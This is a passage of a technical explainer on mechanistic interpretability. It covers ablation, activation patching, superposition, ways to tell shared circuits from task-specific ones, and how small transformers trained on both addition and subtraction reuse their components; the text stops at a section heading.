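# How neural networks trained on several algorithmic tasks organise and share their circuits

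## What it means to find a circuit in a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the constants in these operations, called weights, a little at a time until the outputs match the examples. The result is a program that nobody wrote and that can't simply be read off the weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of recovering it into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis.

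Some researchers look for circuits in small networks that they train on several exactly defined tasks at once, such as addition and subtraction. They want to know whether the tasks use the same parts of the network or each has its own.

### Why researchers use tasks with exact answers

An algorithmic task is one whose correct output follows from an exact rule, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list. Researchers can check explanations of how a network performs such a task. For most of what a large language model does, nobody knows the correct algorithm, so a proposed explanation may look right without being right. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) points out that integer addition is different. Anyone can compute the right answer, and researchers know in advance that the hard cases are sums where a carry runs through several digits.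 A researcher who claims that some component computes the carry can construct inputs on which the claim would fail if it were wrong.

An earlier single-layer network shows how this works. It reached 99% accuracy on addition but answered 555+446 with 0901 instead of 1001. The units sum to 11, so they send a carry to the tens. The tens digits sum to only 9, but the incoming carry makes 10, which should send another carry to the hundreds. The network had components for digit sums and for carries that arise within a single pair of digits, but none for a carry that passes through, which accounts for exactly this error.

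Memorisation is also easy to rule out. Five-digit addition has 10 billion distinct questions, while the later networks of Quirke and colleagues have about 10 million parameters and are trained on fresh questions at each step. A network that gets fewer than ten answers in a million wrong under these conditions must be computing its answers.

Knowing an algorithm that solves a task doesn't tell us which algorithm a network uses. Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. A small transformer learned to do it with a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect. In 2023 Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported that small changes to a network's settings could lead it to learn qualitatively different algorithms for this task. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, a later reply, disputes this for the best-known pair of algorithms,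 arguing that they are the same. Researchers therefore disagree about when two circuits count as the same, even for one task and a network small enough to train on a single machine.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In a small arithmetic network these are single characters, so "325-129=" arrives as eight tokens. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps 128 numbers. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write one layer as

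$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $f_i^{l}$ is what its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds. The stream itself does no processing. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel: what one layer writes stays there for all later layers unless some layer removes it.

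Attention heads move information from one position to another. If $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, a head adds to position $i$ the vector

$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ set how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, and the head recomputes them for each input. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed after training and determine what information the head copies and how that information is represented in its output. In a network trained on addition, a head can attend from the position where the model predicts the answer's last digit to the last digits of both numbers, bringing them together at that position. The heads in a layer work in parallel and each adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can remove one head and leave the others in that layer intact.

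An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result (the ReLU, for example, sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score for each possible next token, and the token with the highest score is the network's answer.

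### Circuits, and how to test for one

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a network's behaviour on a task. The components are attention heads, MLP layers or neurons. A circuit may include a component at only one token position, which researchers call a node. Elhage and colleagues found a circuit of just two heads in small attention-only networks. It continues repeated text. Given "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", the network predicts "urs". At the position of "urs", one head records that the previous token was "D". At the final "D", a head in a later layer locates that record and raises the score of "urs".

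Ablation is the simplest way to test such a claim. The researcher replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and checks what the network can no longer do. The researcher can also do the reverse and ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. Quirke and colleagues did this with a five-digit addition network, keeping the 48 of 152 nodes to which their analysis had assigned a role and replacing the rest with averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 nodes chosen at random.

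That is good evidence for the circuit, but the 94% depends on which values replace those of the other nodes. When the same researchers used values from different inputs, the figure fell to 62%. There is no neutral way to remove a component. Setting its output to zero may give later layers a value that never occurred in training, so the damage can come from that unusual value and tell us little about the missing component. An average can be just as unusual. Rai and colleagues give the example of a component whose outputs lie on a circle and whose average output is the centre, where no real output falls.

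Networks can also compensate for a disabled component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which do little until another head is disabled and then take over part of its function. In one study it cites, the backup made up for about 70% of what was lost. A component may therefore be important even if ablating it seems to do little harm.

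Activation patching is more targeted than ablation. The researcher copies an internal value from one run of the network into another and looks at how the output changes. Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and we want to find where it handles the landmark. We run it on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal values. Then we run it on the Colosseum sentence, replace one component's output with the saved one, and see whether the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Ablating the same component would disturb everything it carries, including that the sentence is in English and concerns a location. The patch preserves that information because both prompts share it.

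Copying a wrong value into a run that works tests whether a component is necessary, while copying a right value into a run that fails tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple arrangements to show how much the results of these two tests can differ.

| How components A and B produce the behaviour | Wrong value into A alone, in a working run | Right value into A alone, in a failing run |
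|---|---|---|
| The network needs both | Behaviour breaks | Nothing changes |
| Either is enough | Nothing changes | Behaviour returns |

A researcher who runs only one of these experiments can miss half the circuit. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of metric and the way the input is corrupted can also change which components appear to matter. Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. This limit is useful for studying networks that do several tasks, because a researcher can keep the numbers, change "+" to "-", and look for the components that respond to the task alone.

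### Superposition

Researchers ablate and patch heads, layers and neurons because these are the units the architecture provides, but a network does not necessarily give each unit a single function. Many neurons and attention heads are polysemantic, meaning that they carry out different functions for different inputs. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input, such as "these two digits sum to nine") than it has neurons or dimensions by letting the features overlap.

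*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

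Features represented as the five corners of a regular pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so one active feature also produces a reading of about 0.31 of its strength (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour, and about −0.81 on each of the two far corners. A ReLU removes the negative readings. The positive ones do the most harm when several features are active together, which seldom happens if each is rare. Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $n$, even though only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular.

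Storing features in superposition is easier than computing with them, and the question of shared circuits is about computation. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs an MLP layer that takes $m$ features and computes, for every pair, whether both are present. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, yet the layer needs only $m^{2/3}$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors. This proves that many small computations can run in the same few neurons with tolerable error, but not that training finds such solutions. In the toy-model experiments, however, trained networks did compute absolute values in superposition.

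*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that a network which computes in superposition must have polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features each. Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, because a network with enough neurons for all its features can still represent them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. So a neuron that matters for both addition and subtraction doesn't prove superposition. Sharkey and colleagues add that it remains unsettled whether the superposition hypothesis is a fundamental fact about networks or merely a useful way of describing them.

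### Two ways of telling a network which task to do

One way to make a network do the right task out of several is to include the task in the input. The mixed networks of Quirke and colleagues receive "325-129=" or "325+129=", where the operator is a token like any other. In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, Li and McClelland (2022) put a task token beside a list of coloured, textured shapes. The token specifies whether to copy the list, reverse it, or group or sort it in one of four ways, so the same list has six correct outputs.

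The other solution is to give each task its own output. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) gives a two-layer transformer two numbers between 0 and 96 and no operator. Two output heads, which are final matrices unrelated to attention heads, compute scores from the network's final vector. One is for the sum and the other for the product, both modulo 97. Together they hold roughly 25,000 of the network's 303,000 parameters. The tasks share all the other parameters by design, but they may use different parts of the shared network.

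How the task is specified determines what a researcher can find. If an operator or task token specifies it, attention must carry that information from the token to the positions that produce the answer. A researcher can trace this information and test which components respond to it. A network with separate output heads doesn't have to identify the task from the input, because it computes both answers every time and the user picks the one they want. Researchers can use such a network to study whether two algorithms share weights, but not how a network switches between them.

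The two designs may also differ in how much overlap they encourage, if the toy model's results carry over. In that model, overlapping features interfere little when they are rarely active together. An operator token selects one task per input, so the other task's features can stay inactive, though they may not. With separate output heads, the network has to compute both results at once on every input.

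### The question, and its possible answers

Neel Nanda, a co-author of several of the papers above, included this question in a list of open problems. In Problem 3.11, he proposes training a model on several algorithmic tasks that researchers already understand, such as modular addition and modular subtraction with two different outputs, and comparing it with models trained on each task separately. He asks whether it learns the same circuits, whether there is superposition, and how the answer interacts with grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has memorised its training examples.

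The network might have a separate circuit for each task, or one circuit that the tasks share. For example, 3 − 5 gives the same result as 3 + 2 modulo 7, so a network could subtract by converting the 5 to a 2 and then using its addition circuit. The circuits might also partly overlap, either because they have some steps in common or because different computations use the same neurons in superposition.

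All of these can happen, even within one family of networks. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) covers attention-only models that fit several regression problems at once. With two problems and four attention heads, training gave each problem its own pair of heads. With three heads, at least one head served both problems. With fewer than three, the problems shared the same weights. Regression differs from addition, but the example suggests that the answer to Nanda's question could depend on the network's capacity.

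Networks trained on the same single task also differ from each other, which complicates the comparison he proposes. Quirke and colleagues found the same sub-tasks in all 27 of their accurate addition and mixed networks, but the heads that carried them out varied from one network to the next. A head-by-head comparison would therefore find differences that have nothing to do with the second task, so the comparison has to be between the steps of the algorithm. The result also depends on what counts as a part of a network. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that heads and neurons are the natural units, and two circuits that share every neuron may still be separate if each uses its own directions in the space those neurons span.

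## How to tell shared components from task-specific ones, and both from delegation

Before researchers can compare the circuits for two tasks, they need to determine which components each task uses. The most direct test is to remove one component at a time and measure the network's accuracy on every task after each removal. The results form a cross-task ablation matrix, with a row for each component and a column for each task. Here is an invented example for a three-component network that adds numbers and sorts lists.

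| Component removed | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on sorting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 98% |
| 2 | 95% | 15% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |

A component is task-specific if removing it harms one task and leaves the others nearly intact, and shared if removing it harms two or more. These definitions require a threshold for harm, so suppose it is a loss of more than 10 percentage points. Removing component 1 or 3 harms addition, and removing component 2 or 3 harms sorting. The addition circuit is therefore {1, 3} and the sorting circuit is {2, 3}. Component 3 is shared, and the other two are task-specific.

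### Structural overlap

Structural overlap measures how far two circuits consist of the same parts. It is the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union:

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{|C_A \cap C_B|}{|C_A \cup C_B|}$$

The overlap is 0 for circuits with no components in common and 1 for identical circuits. In the example, the circuits have one component in common out of three in total, so the overlap is 1/3.

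For the same network, that number depends heavily on the threshold. If a loss of 4 points counts as harm, component 2 joins the addition circuit and the overlap rises to 2/3. If only a loss of more than 73 points counts, the addition circuit shrinks to component 1, and the overlap is 0.

An overlap figure also means little without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance and which units were counted. In a network of three components, two circuits of two components each must share at least one, so 1/3 is the lowest possible overlap and is not evidence that the tasks share a mechanism. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and checked each overlap against what random selection would produce. When they counted heads and MLP layers, every pair of tasks had an overlap of at least about 0.25. When they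 counted the connections between those components, of which the model has 32,491, the overlap was often only 0.05 to 0.15.

Overlap between circuits for different tasks also needs to be compared with the overlap between circuits for the same task. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) splits the examples of a single task in half, finds a circuit from each half, and measures how much the two overlap. Any shortfall from 1 comes from noise, since the task is the same. The method of finding circuits can affect overlap more than the task does, so overlaps are only comparable if the same method produced all the circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two automated methods to language models. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped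 by 0.56 on average.

### Running one task with another task's circuit

Overlap gives every component the same weight, although some matter far more than others. Cross-task faithfulness avoids this by testing whether one task's circuit can do another task. The researcher gives the network inputs for task A, keeps only the parts in task B's circuit working normally, and replaces the values of everything else. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compute it for each input as

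$$F(A,B) = \frac{m_{A \leftarrow B} - \tilde{m}_A}{m_A - \tilde{m}_A}$$

and average over inputs. Here $m_A$ is the intact network's score on task A, $\tilde{m}_A$ is its score when the input has been altered so that a different answer is correct, and $m_{A \leftarrow B}$ is the score with only B's circuit working normally. A value of 1 means that B's circuit does task A as well as the whole network, and 0 means that it does no better than the altered input. If $m_A$ and $\tilde{m}_A$ are close together, the division can turn a trivial difference into a large score.

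Each circuit in the invented network leaves out only one of the three components, so the matrix already gives its accuracy on the other task. Running sorting with the addition circuit {1, 3} means removing component 2, which leaves 15% accuracy. Running addition with the sorting circuit {2, 3} means removing component 1, which leaves 20%. On their own tasks, the two circuits reach 95% and 98%. Sharing component 3 therefore doesn't enable either circuit to do the other's task.

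Unlike overlap, cross-task faithfulness can depend on which circuit is tested on which task. Hanna and colleagues studied one task that asks for a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems") and another that asks which country a capital belongs to. The two circuits had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains its higher score. Across all their task pairs, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86), but much of that correlation comes from pairs whose circuits share almost nothing or almost everything. For moderate overlaps, they found that overlap and faithfulness predict little about each other.

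A circuit for one task can also score highly on another because the two tasks have similar correct answers. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer on ten string operations, including copying a string and swapping its first and last symbols. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swapping, but the correct answers to the two tasks can differ only at the ends of the string. When they scored only the positions where the answers differ, the score fell to 0.01. Anyone who compares tasks with similar outputs needs this check.

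The replacement values may also carry information about the task. Kisako and colleagues take them from other inputs for the same task, so the parts outside the circuit still indicate that the task is A. A circuit can then score well without containing the components that recognise the task. Mondorf and colleagues instead use averages from the task for which they found the circuit, which also doesn't test the circuit alone. They conclude that the copy circuit keeps copying even when the input asks for a swap, but some of that persistence could come from averages that indicate copying.

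### Specificity

Specificity is how much more a circuit matters for its own task than for others. Li and Subramani measure it by removing whole circuits. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit, the specificity gap for task A is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks. A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit does as much damage to A as removing A's own.

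For the invented network, this takes two more measurements, because the matrix covers only single removals. Suppose that removing the addition circuit (components 1 and 3) leaves 10% on addition, and removing the sorting circuit (components 2 and 3) leaves 28%. Addition then loses 90 points without its own circuit and 72 without the sorting circuit, a gap of 18. The gap is small, even though component 1 matters much more to addition than component 2 does, because component 3 belongs to both circuits and both removals include the damage from losing it.

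Li and Subramani therefore also split each pair of circuits into the shared part and the parts unique to each circuit, and remove each part separately. In the example, component 3 is shared, and components 1 and 2 each belong to only one circuit. Removing component 1 lowers performance on addition by 80 points and removing component 2 lowers it by 5, so the difference that the shared component obscured is visible again. They also remove random sets of components from outside the circuit, matched in size and component type. Removing any large part of a network is likely to do some damage, so only the damage beyond this control is evidence about the circuit. In language models, this excess damage was close to zero for whole heads and MLP layers and much larger for single neurons.

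### One function or several in a shared component

Suppose the invented network takes two numbers and either adds or sorts them. Component 3 might encode how large each number is, which both tasks need. Or it might hold two unrelated functions, as superposition allows, computing a carry when the network adds and marking which number comes first when it sorts. In either case, removing the component disrupts both tasks, and the row reads 30% and 25%.

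Patching can help test whether two tasks share a component. The researcher runs the network on "sort 7 2", saves component 3's output, and copies it into a run on "add 7 2". If the component encodes the size of the numbers in the same way for both tasks, the answer should still be 9. Copying the output from "sort 8 2" instead should change the answer to 10. If both predictions hold, that is good evidence for one shared function. Failure is harder to interpret, because the component could provide the same information in a different form for each task.

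Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, tested more directly for a single function. They trained a recurrent network, which updates the same set of units repeatedly, to remember a direction and then point either the same way or the opposite way. A separate input indicated which task to do. They changed this input from one task's value to the other's in small steps and tracked the states in which the network's activity could settle. A ring of such states, which stored the remembered direction, persisted at every step, so the two tasks used the same memory and not merely the same units. The task input determined which way the activity moved before it reached the ring. Networks nearly ten times as large also shared such structures, which suggests that a shortage of units wasn't the reason for sharing.

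Even when a shared component has a single function, that function may be one that every task needs. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* treats overlap between tasks as established evidence of shared computation. Li and Subramani object that earlier studies inferred a shared algorithm from shared components without ruling out that every task needs those components. For example, a layer that turns tokens into usable vectors would appear in the circuits for both addition and grammar. The objection seems right to me in one respect, which is easy to test. If a component also matters for tasks unrelated to arithmetic, its presence in two arithmetic circuits is weak evidence that they share a method.

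The opposite mistake is to call a component task-specific when other, untested tasks would also use it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip from an early Atari console and removed its transistors one at a time to see which of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. A few stopped only one game, so some of them would look like "Donkey Kong transistors" in an ablation matrix. Jonas and Kording call that finding grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding bits, that only one of the three games needed. Similarly, component 1 of the invented network may look specific to addition only because nobody tested subtraction.

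Low overlap doesn't prove that two tasks use different algorithms either. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) found that the attention heads that mattered for addition in Gemma-2-2b changed with the number of digits in the numbers being added. They infer that the model switches algorithms. It may, but a network could also run the same steps in different heads, and their comparison defines a change of structure as a change of algorithm. Kisako and colleagues are more cautious about their own low overlaps, since a few connections with large effects may support several tasks.

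### False entries in the matrix

Some entries in an ablation matrix reflect the effects of the ablation method rather than the component's function. Ablation can pass unusual values to later layers, which may harm every task that depends on those layers and so tends to make components look shared. A component that looks shared under only one kind of replacement value may therefore not be shared.

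Backup components cause the opposite error. Suppose component 1 works on both tasks but another component can replace it in sorting. Removing component 1 then harms only addition, so it looks task-specific. To find such cases, researchers have to remove components in combination, and 100 components already form 4,950 pairs. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* uses a method that needs fewer tests, reporting each task's performance with one group of neurons removed and also with only that group active. The second measurement can show that a group is able to do a task that the network can also do without it.

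### A definition of delegation

Even a perfect ablation matrix would show only which components each task needs, not how the network comes to use one component for addition and another for sorting. One possibility is delegation, in which information about the task determines which specialised components the network uses.

The term has no standard definition in this field. The nearest established one is conditional computation, which the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines as selecting parts of a network for execution depending on the input. Mixture-of-experts models are built this way: as *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) describes, a gating module sends each token to a few blocks of parameters and the rest of the layer stays idle. An ordinary transformer has no such gate. It runs every head and every MLP layer on every input, so a definition of delegation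 has to refer to what the components compute and not to whether they run. Three conditions do this:

1. The network contains a task signal, which is information about which task to do that later components use.
2. Changing the task signal, with the rest of the input fixed, changes which specialised components do the work.
3. The specialised components that the signal doesn't select do not compute an answer to their own task.

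To establish that there is a task signal, a researcher has to change the task information in the network's internal values and see the output change. Being able to read that information isn't enough, because later components may ignore it. Xu's network with separate outputs for sums and products receives no information about which answer the user wants, so it can't delegate in this sense.

Repeating the ablations with a different signal tests whether the network changes components. If it does, then on the same numbers, removing component 1 should ruin the answer only when the signal is "add", and removing component 2 should ruin it only when the signal is "sort".

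The condition on unselected components is the hardest to check. While the network adds 7 and 2, component 2 still produces some output, which may contain the sorted list "2 7". If a researcher can recover the list from that output, the component has done its task and the network has not used the result. Failing to recover the list is weaker evidence that the component didn't sort the numbers, because the output may contain the list in a form the researcher didn't look for.

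A network can delegate tasks and still share components between them. *Biologically-Motivated Learning Model for Instructed Visual Processing* (2023) describes a network designed to select a sub-network before it processes an image. The instruction activates neurons in one part of the network, and these determine which neurons in the other part may process the image. The sub-networks that different instructions select can overlap.

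### Two networks with the same ablation matrix

Two hypothetical networks can each add or sort a pair of numbers. Both have the three components from before. Component 3 encodes the numbers, component 1 adds them and component 2 sorts them. Both networks also have a selector that reads the task signal. In the compute-all network, components 1 and 2 both process every input, and the selector then passes one of the two answers to the output. *A Neural Architecture Mimicking Humans End-to-End for Natural Language Inference* (2016) uses a softer version of this design, in which a gate weights the outputs of several operators. In the select-first network, the selector comes before components 1 and 2 and activates only one of them.

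Only the select-first network delegates, yet it and the compute-all network can have identical ablation matrices. In both, removing component 1 ruins addition, and removing component 3 or the selector ruins both tasks. Removing component 2 doesn't affect addition in either network, because the compute-all network discards the sorted list during addition and the select-first network never produces it. More accurate ablations wouldn't distinguish the networks, because they differ in what component 2 does when its output isn't needed.

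Changing the task signal at different depths does separate them. The table shows what each network should output when the input is "add 7 2".

| Intervention | Compute-all network | Select-first network |
|---|---|---|
| Remove component 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Change the signal to "sort" before components 1 and 2 run | 2 7 | 2 7 |
| Change the signal to "sort" only after they have run | 2 7 | 9 |

After the late change, the compute-all network can still output the sorted list because component 2 has already produced it. The select-first network can't, because component 2 was inactive when it could have sorted the numbers and nothing after that point reads the signal.

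In a trained network, the researcher has to find out which layers count as late. One way is to change the signal at each layer in turn, find the last layer where the change still switches the answer, and compare it with the layers where the sorting components act. If changing the signal after those layers still switches the answer, the network must already have computed both answers, unless later components can also sort. To check for this, the researcher can remove component 2 from the altered run and see whether the sorted list still appears. If it does, something other than component 2 produced it.

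The new signal also has to come from a run on different numbers. If the researcher copies a whole residual stream vector from a late layer of a run on "sort 7 2", the vector may already contain the finished answer, and even a select-first network would then output "2 7". If the vector comes from "sort 9 4" instead, an output of "2 7" means that the network sorted its own numbers, while "4 9" means that the copied vector contained the answer.

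A late change that has no effect is harder to interpret. The network may have selected first, or attention may have copied the task signal to several token positions, so that the other copies still determine the answer when one is changed. The researcher would have to change every copy before concluding that the network delegates. Some networks may also fall between the two designs and compute both answers for a few layers before one fades. In these networks, the last layer at which changing the task signal still switches the answer indicates how long the unused answer remains available.

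## Reusing the same components: networks that add and subtract

On paper, addition and subtraction both work column by column, and a column can affect its left-hand neighbour through a carry in addition or a borrow in subtraction. A network trained on both might therefore use many of the same components for each. Quirke and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, subtraction or both, and traced what the models' components did.

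The reported number of trained networks differs between versions of the paper. The February 2025 version reports 44, but the groups in its abstract add up to 40 and its tables list 41. A later version reports 46, which matches its tables: 16 networks for addition, 7 for subtraction and 23 mixed networks that do both. Of the mixed networks, 9 started from random weights and 14 from the weights of an already trained addition network. According to the same tables, 29 of the 46 networks made fewer than ten errors in a million questions: 13 addition, 2 subtraction and 14 mixed.

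Nearly all of the networks have two or three layers with three or four attention heads each. Random training questions would rarely include the hard cases. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so a question like 44444+55556, where a carry from the units runs through four columns that each sum to 9, comes up about once in 22,000. The researchers therefore altered 60% of the training questions to make long carries, negative answers and other rare cases more common.

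### How the networks add

People add from right to left, so when they reach a column they know whether a carry comes into it. The networks write the answer from left to right, even though its first digit can depend on the last digits of the question. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) studied the single-layer network, which handles each digit in its own stream. It can't pass a carry through a column, so it gets 555+446 wrong. Networks with two or more layers can, and Quirke, Neo and Barez derived an algorithm for them from attention patterns, ablations and how the outputs of individual nodes cluster.

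Number the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units, and call the two digits in column $n$ $D_n$ and $D'_n$. The algorithm takes the last digit of each column's sum,

$$SA_n = (D_n + D'_n) \bmod 10,$$

and puts the column into one of three carry classes:

$$ST_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \ge 10 \\ U & \text{if } D_n + D'_n = 9 \\ 0 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \le 8 \end{cases}$$

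A column that sums to 10 or more always sends a carry to the left, and one that sums to 8 or less never does. A column that sums to exactly 9 is uncertain ($U$), because it sends a carry only if it receives one. In the units column, a sum of 9 never sends a carry, since none can come in from the right.

To settle the uncertain columns, the algorithm combines classes two at a time. It keeps the class on the left unless that is $U$, in which case it takes the one on the right. So an uncertain column ends up with the class of the nearest column to its right that isn't uncertain. The result, $SV_n$, is the carry that actually leaves column $n$. Each answer digit is $(SA_n + SV_{n-1}) \bmod 10$, except that the units digit is just $SA_0$, and the leading digit of the answer is the carry out of the leftmost column. For 44444+55556 this gives:

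| | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4+5 | 4+5 | 4+5 | 4+5 | 4+6 |
| Last digit of the sum | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Carry class | U | U | U | U | 1 |
| Carry out of the column | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The carry out of the ten-thousands column puts a 1 in front, so the answer is 100000. If the second number were 55555, the units would also sum to 9, no column would carry, and the answer would be 099999. Changing the last digit of the question changes all six digits of the answer.

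In one five-digit network, Quirke and colleagues assign these steps to particular nodes. The network classifies the hundreds column when it reads the hundreds digit of the second number, and the tens column one token later. At the units digit it combines the classes of the tens and units, which in the example turns a $U$ into a 1. At "=" it also includes the thousands and ten-thousands, which gives it the leading 1 in time to write it.

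A computer program that follows these steps got a million additions right. To test whether the networks follow them too, the researchers patched values in two addition networks and two mixed ones. When a patch changed only the carry that mattered for a certain answer digit, only that digit changed. Patches that left the carry unchanged had no such effect.

The networks follow the algorithm's timing less closely. The algorithm settles every carry by the "=" token, but in the networks the settled carry becomes readable only near the answer digit that needs it, with a delay of two tokens for five- and six-digit numbers and three tokens for eight-digit numbers. The researchers also didn't show that any single head picks out the column that decides the carry. Their patches are good evidence that the networks settle long carries and use them correctly, but weaker evidence for the exact order of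 the steps.

### How the networks subtract

Subtraction follows the same plan. The algorithm computes the digit $MD_n = (D_n - D'_n) \bmod 10$ in each column. A column borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower digit and doesn't if it is larger. If the digits are equal, the column borrows only if the column to its right borrows from it.

For 325−129, subtracting each column modulo 10 gives the digits 2, 0 and 6. The units have to borrow because 5 is less than 9, and the hundreds don't. The tens are uncertain because their digits are equal, so they pass on the borrow from the units. Subtracting 1 from both the hundreds and the tens, again modulo 10, turns 2, 0, 6 into 1, 9, 6, the correct answer.

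In 325−329, the hundreds and tens are both uncertain and the units have to borrow, so the borrow continues past the leftmost column. The second number is therefore larger and the answer is negative. The algorithm replaces the digits $MD_n$ with the reversed difference $ND_n = (D'_n - D_n) \bmod 10$, applies the borrows for the reversed subtraction, and gets −004.

A mixed network must therefore handle three classes of question. The last column of this table shows the resulting digit, before any carry or borrow, for a position where the first number has an 8 and the second has a 1.

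| Question class | Operator in the question | Sign of the answer | Digit for 8 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | + | + | 9 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | − | + | 7 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | − | − | 3 |

Telling all three classes apart requires both symbols. The networks write the sign as the first character of the answer, then read it back when they compute the digits. They also treat a positive answer as more likely if the first digit of the question is 8 or 9, a rule of thumb that is not part of the exact algorithm.

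The two algorithms match so closely because subtraction can be rewritten as addition. If each digit $D'_n$ of the second number is replaced with $9 - D'_n$, the new column sum $D_n + 9 - D'_n$ is at least 10 when the upper digit was larger, exactly 9 when the digits were equal, and at most 8 when the upper digit was smaller. These are the three carry classes from addition, except that a carry now means no borrow is needed. A network could therefore subtract by converting the second number, running its addition circuit with an extra 1 in the units, and correcting for negative answers. Patching provides the evidence on whether the mixed networks do this, which is a separate question from whether they use the same nodes for both operations.

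### Copying an addition network into a larger one

Quirke and colleagues tested whether a network could reuse an addition circuit for subtraction. They copied the weights of a two-layer, three-head addition network into the first two layers and first three heads of a larger network, typically with three layers and four heads. They then trained the larger network on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Most of these networks soon did both operations accurately.

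The researchers counted the nodes that mattered for each class of question in one of the networks that add and subtract. It used 96 nodes, 48 of which came from the addition network. The last column in the table is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Question class | All 96 nodes | 48 inserted nodes | Other 48 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 | 30 |
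| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 | 24 |

Of the 48 inserted nodes, all but 6 serve addition and all but 8 serve positive-answer subtraction, so at least 34 serve both. In the February 2025 version, a node map of a six-digit network with 98 used nodes shows 39 of 48 inserted nodes serving two or three classes.

The overlap of 34 nodes is about what chance would produce, since 42 nodes and 40 nodes drawn at random from the same 48 would have 35 in common on average. The large size of both sets still needs explaining, because it means that nearly every node from the addition network also matters for subtraction. The nodes' roles are more informative than the size of the overlap. Nodes that had computed the digit sum typically came to handle the digit difference and the reversed difference as well. Nodes that had handled carries came to handle borrows.

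The amount of sharing may be higher than the table suggests, because ablating one node at a time misses nodes that can stand in for each other. Quirke and colleagues ablated everything outside their map of a six-digit mixed network. The network retained 89% of its accuracy on addition, but only about 50% on positive-answer subtraction and 37% on negative-answer subtraction. Several heads in the last layer deliver the borrow, but removing any one of them did almost nothing, so the map left out this role, although it listed the heads as useful for something else. Restoring about ten such nodes raised accuracy on subtraction to at least 94% of its original level. Adding random nodes had little effect until there were about 80.

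### Whether copying the weights caused the reuse

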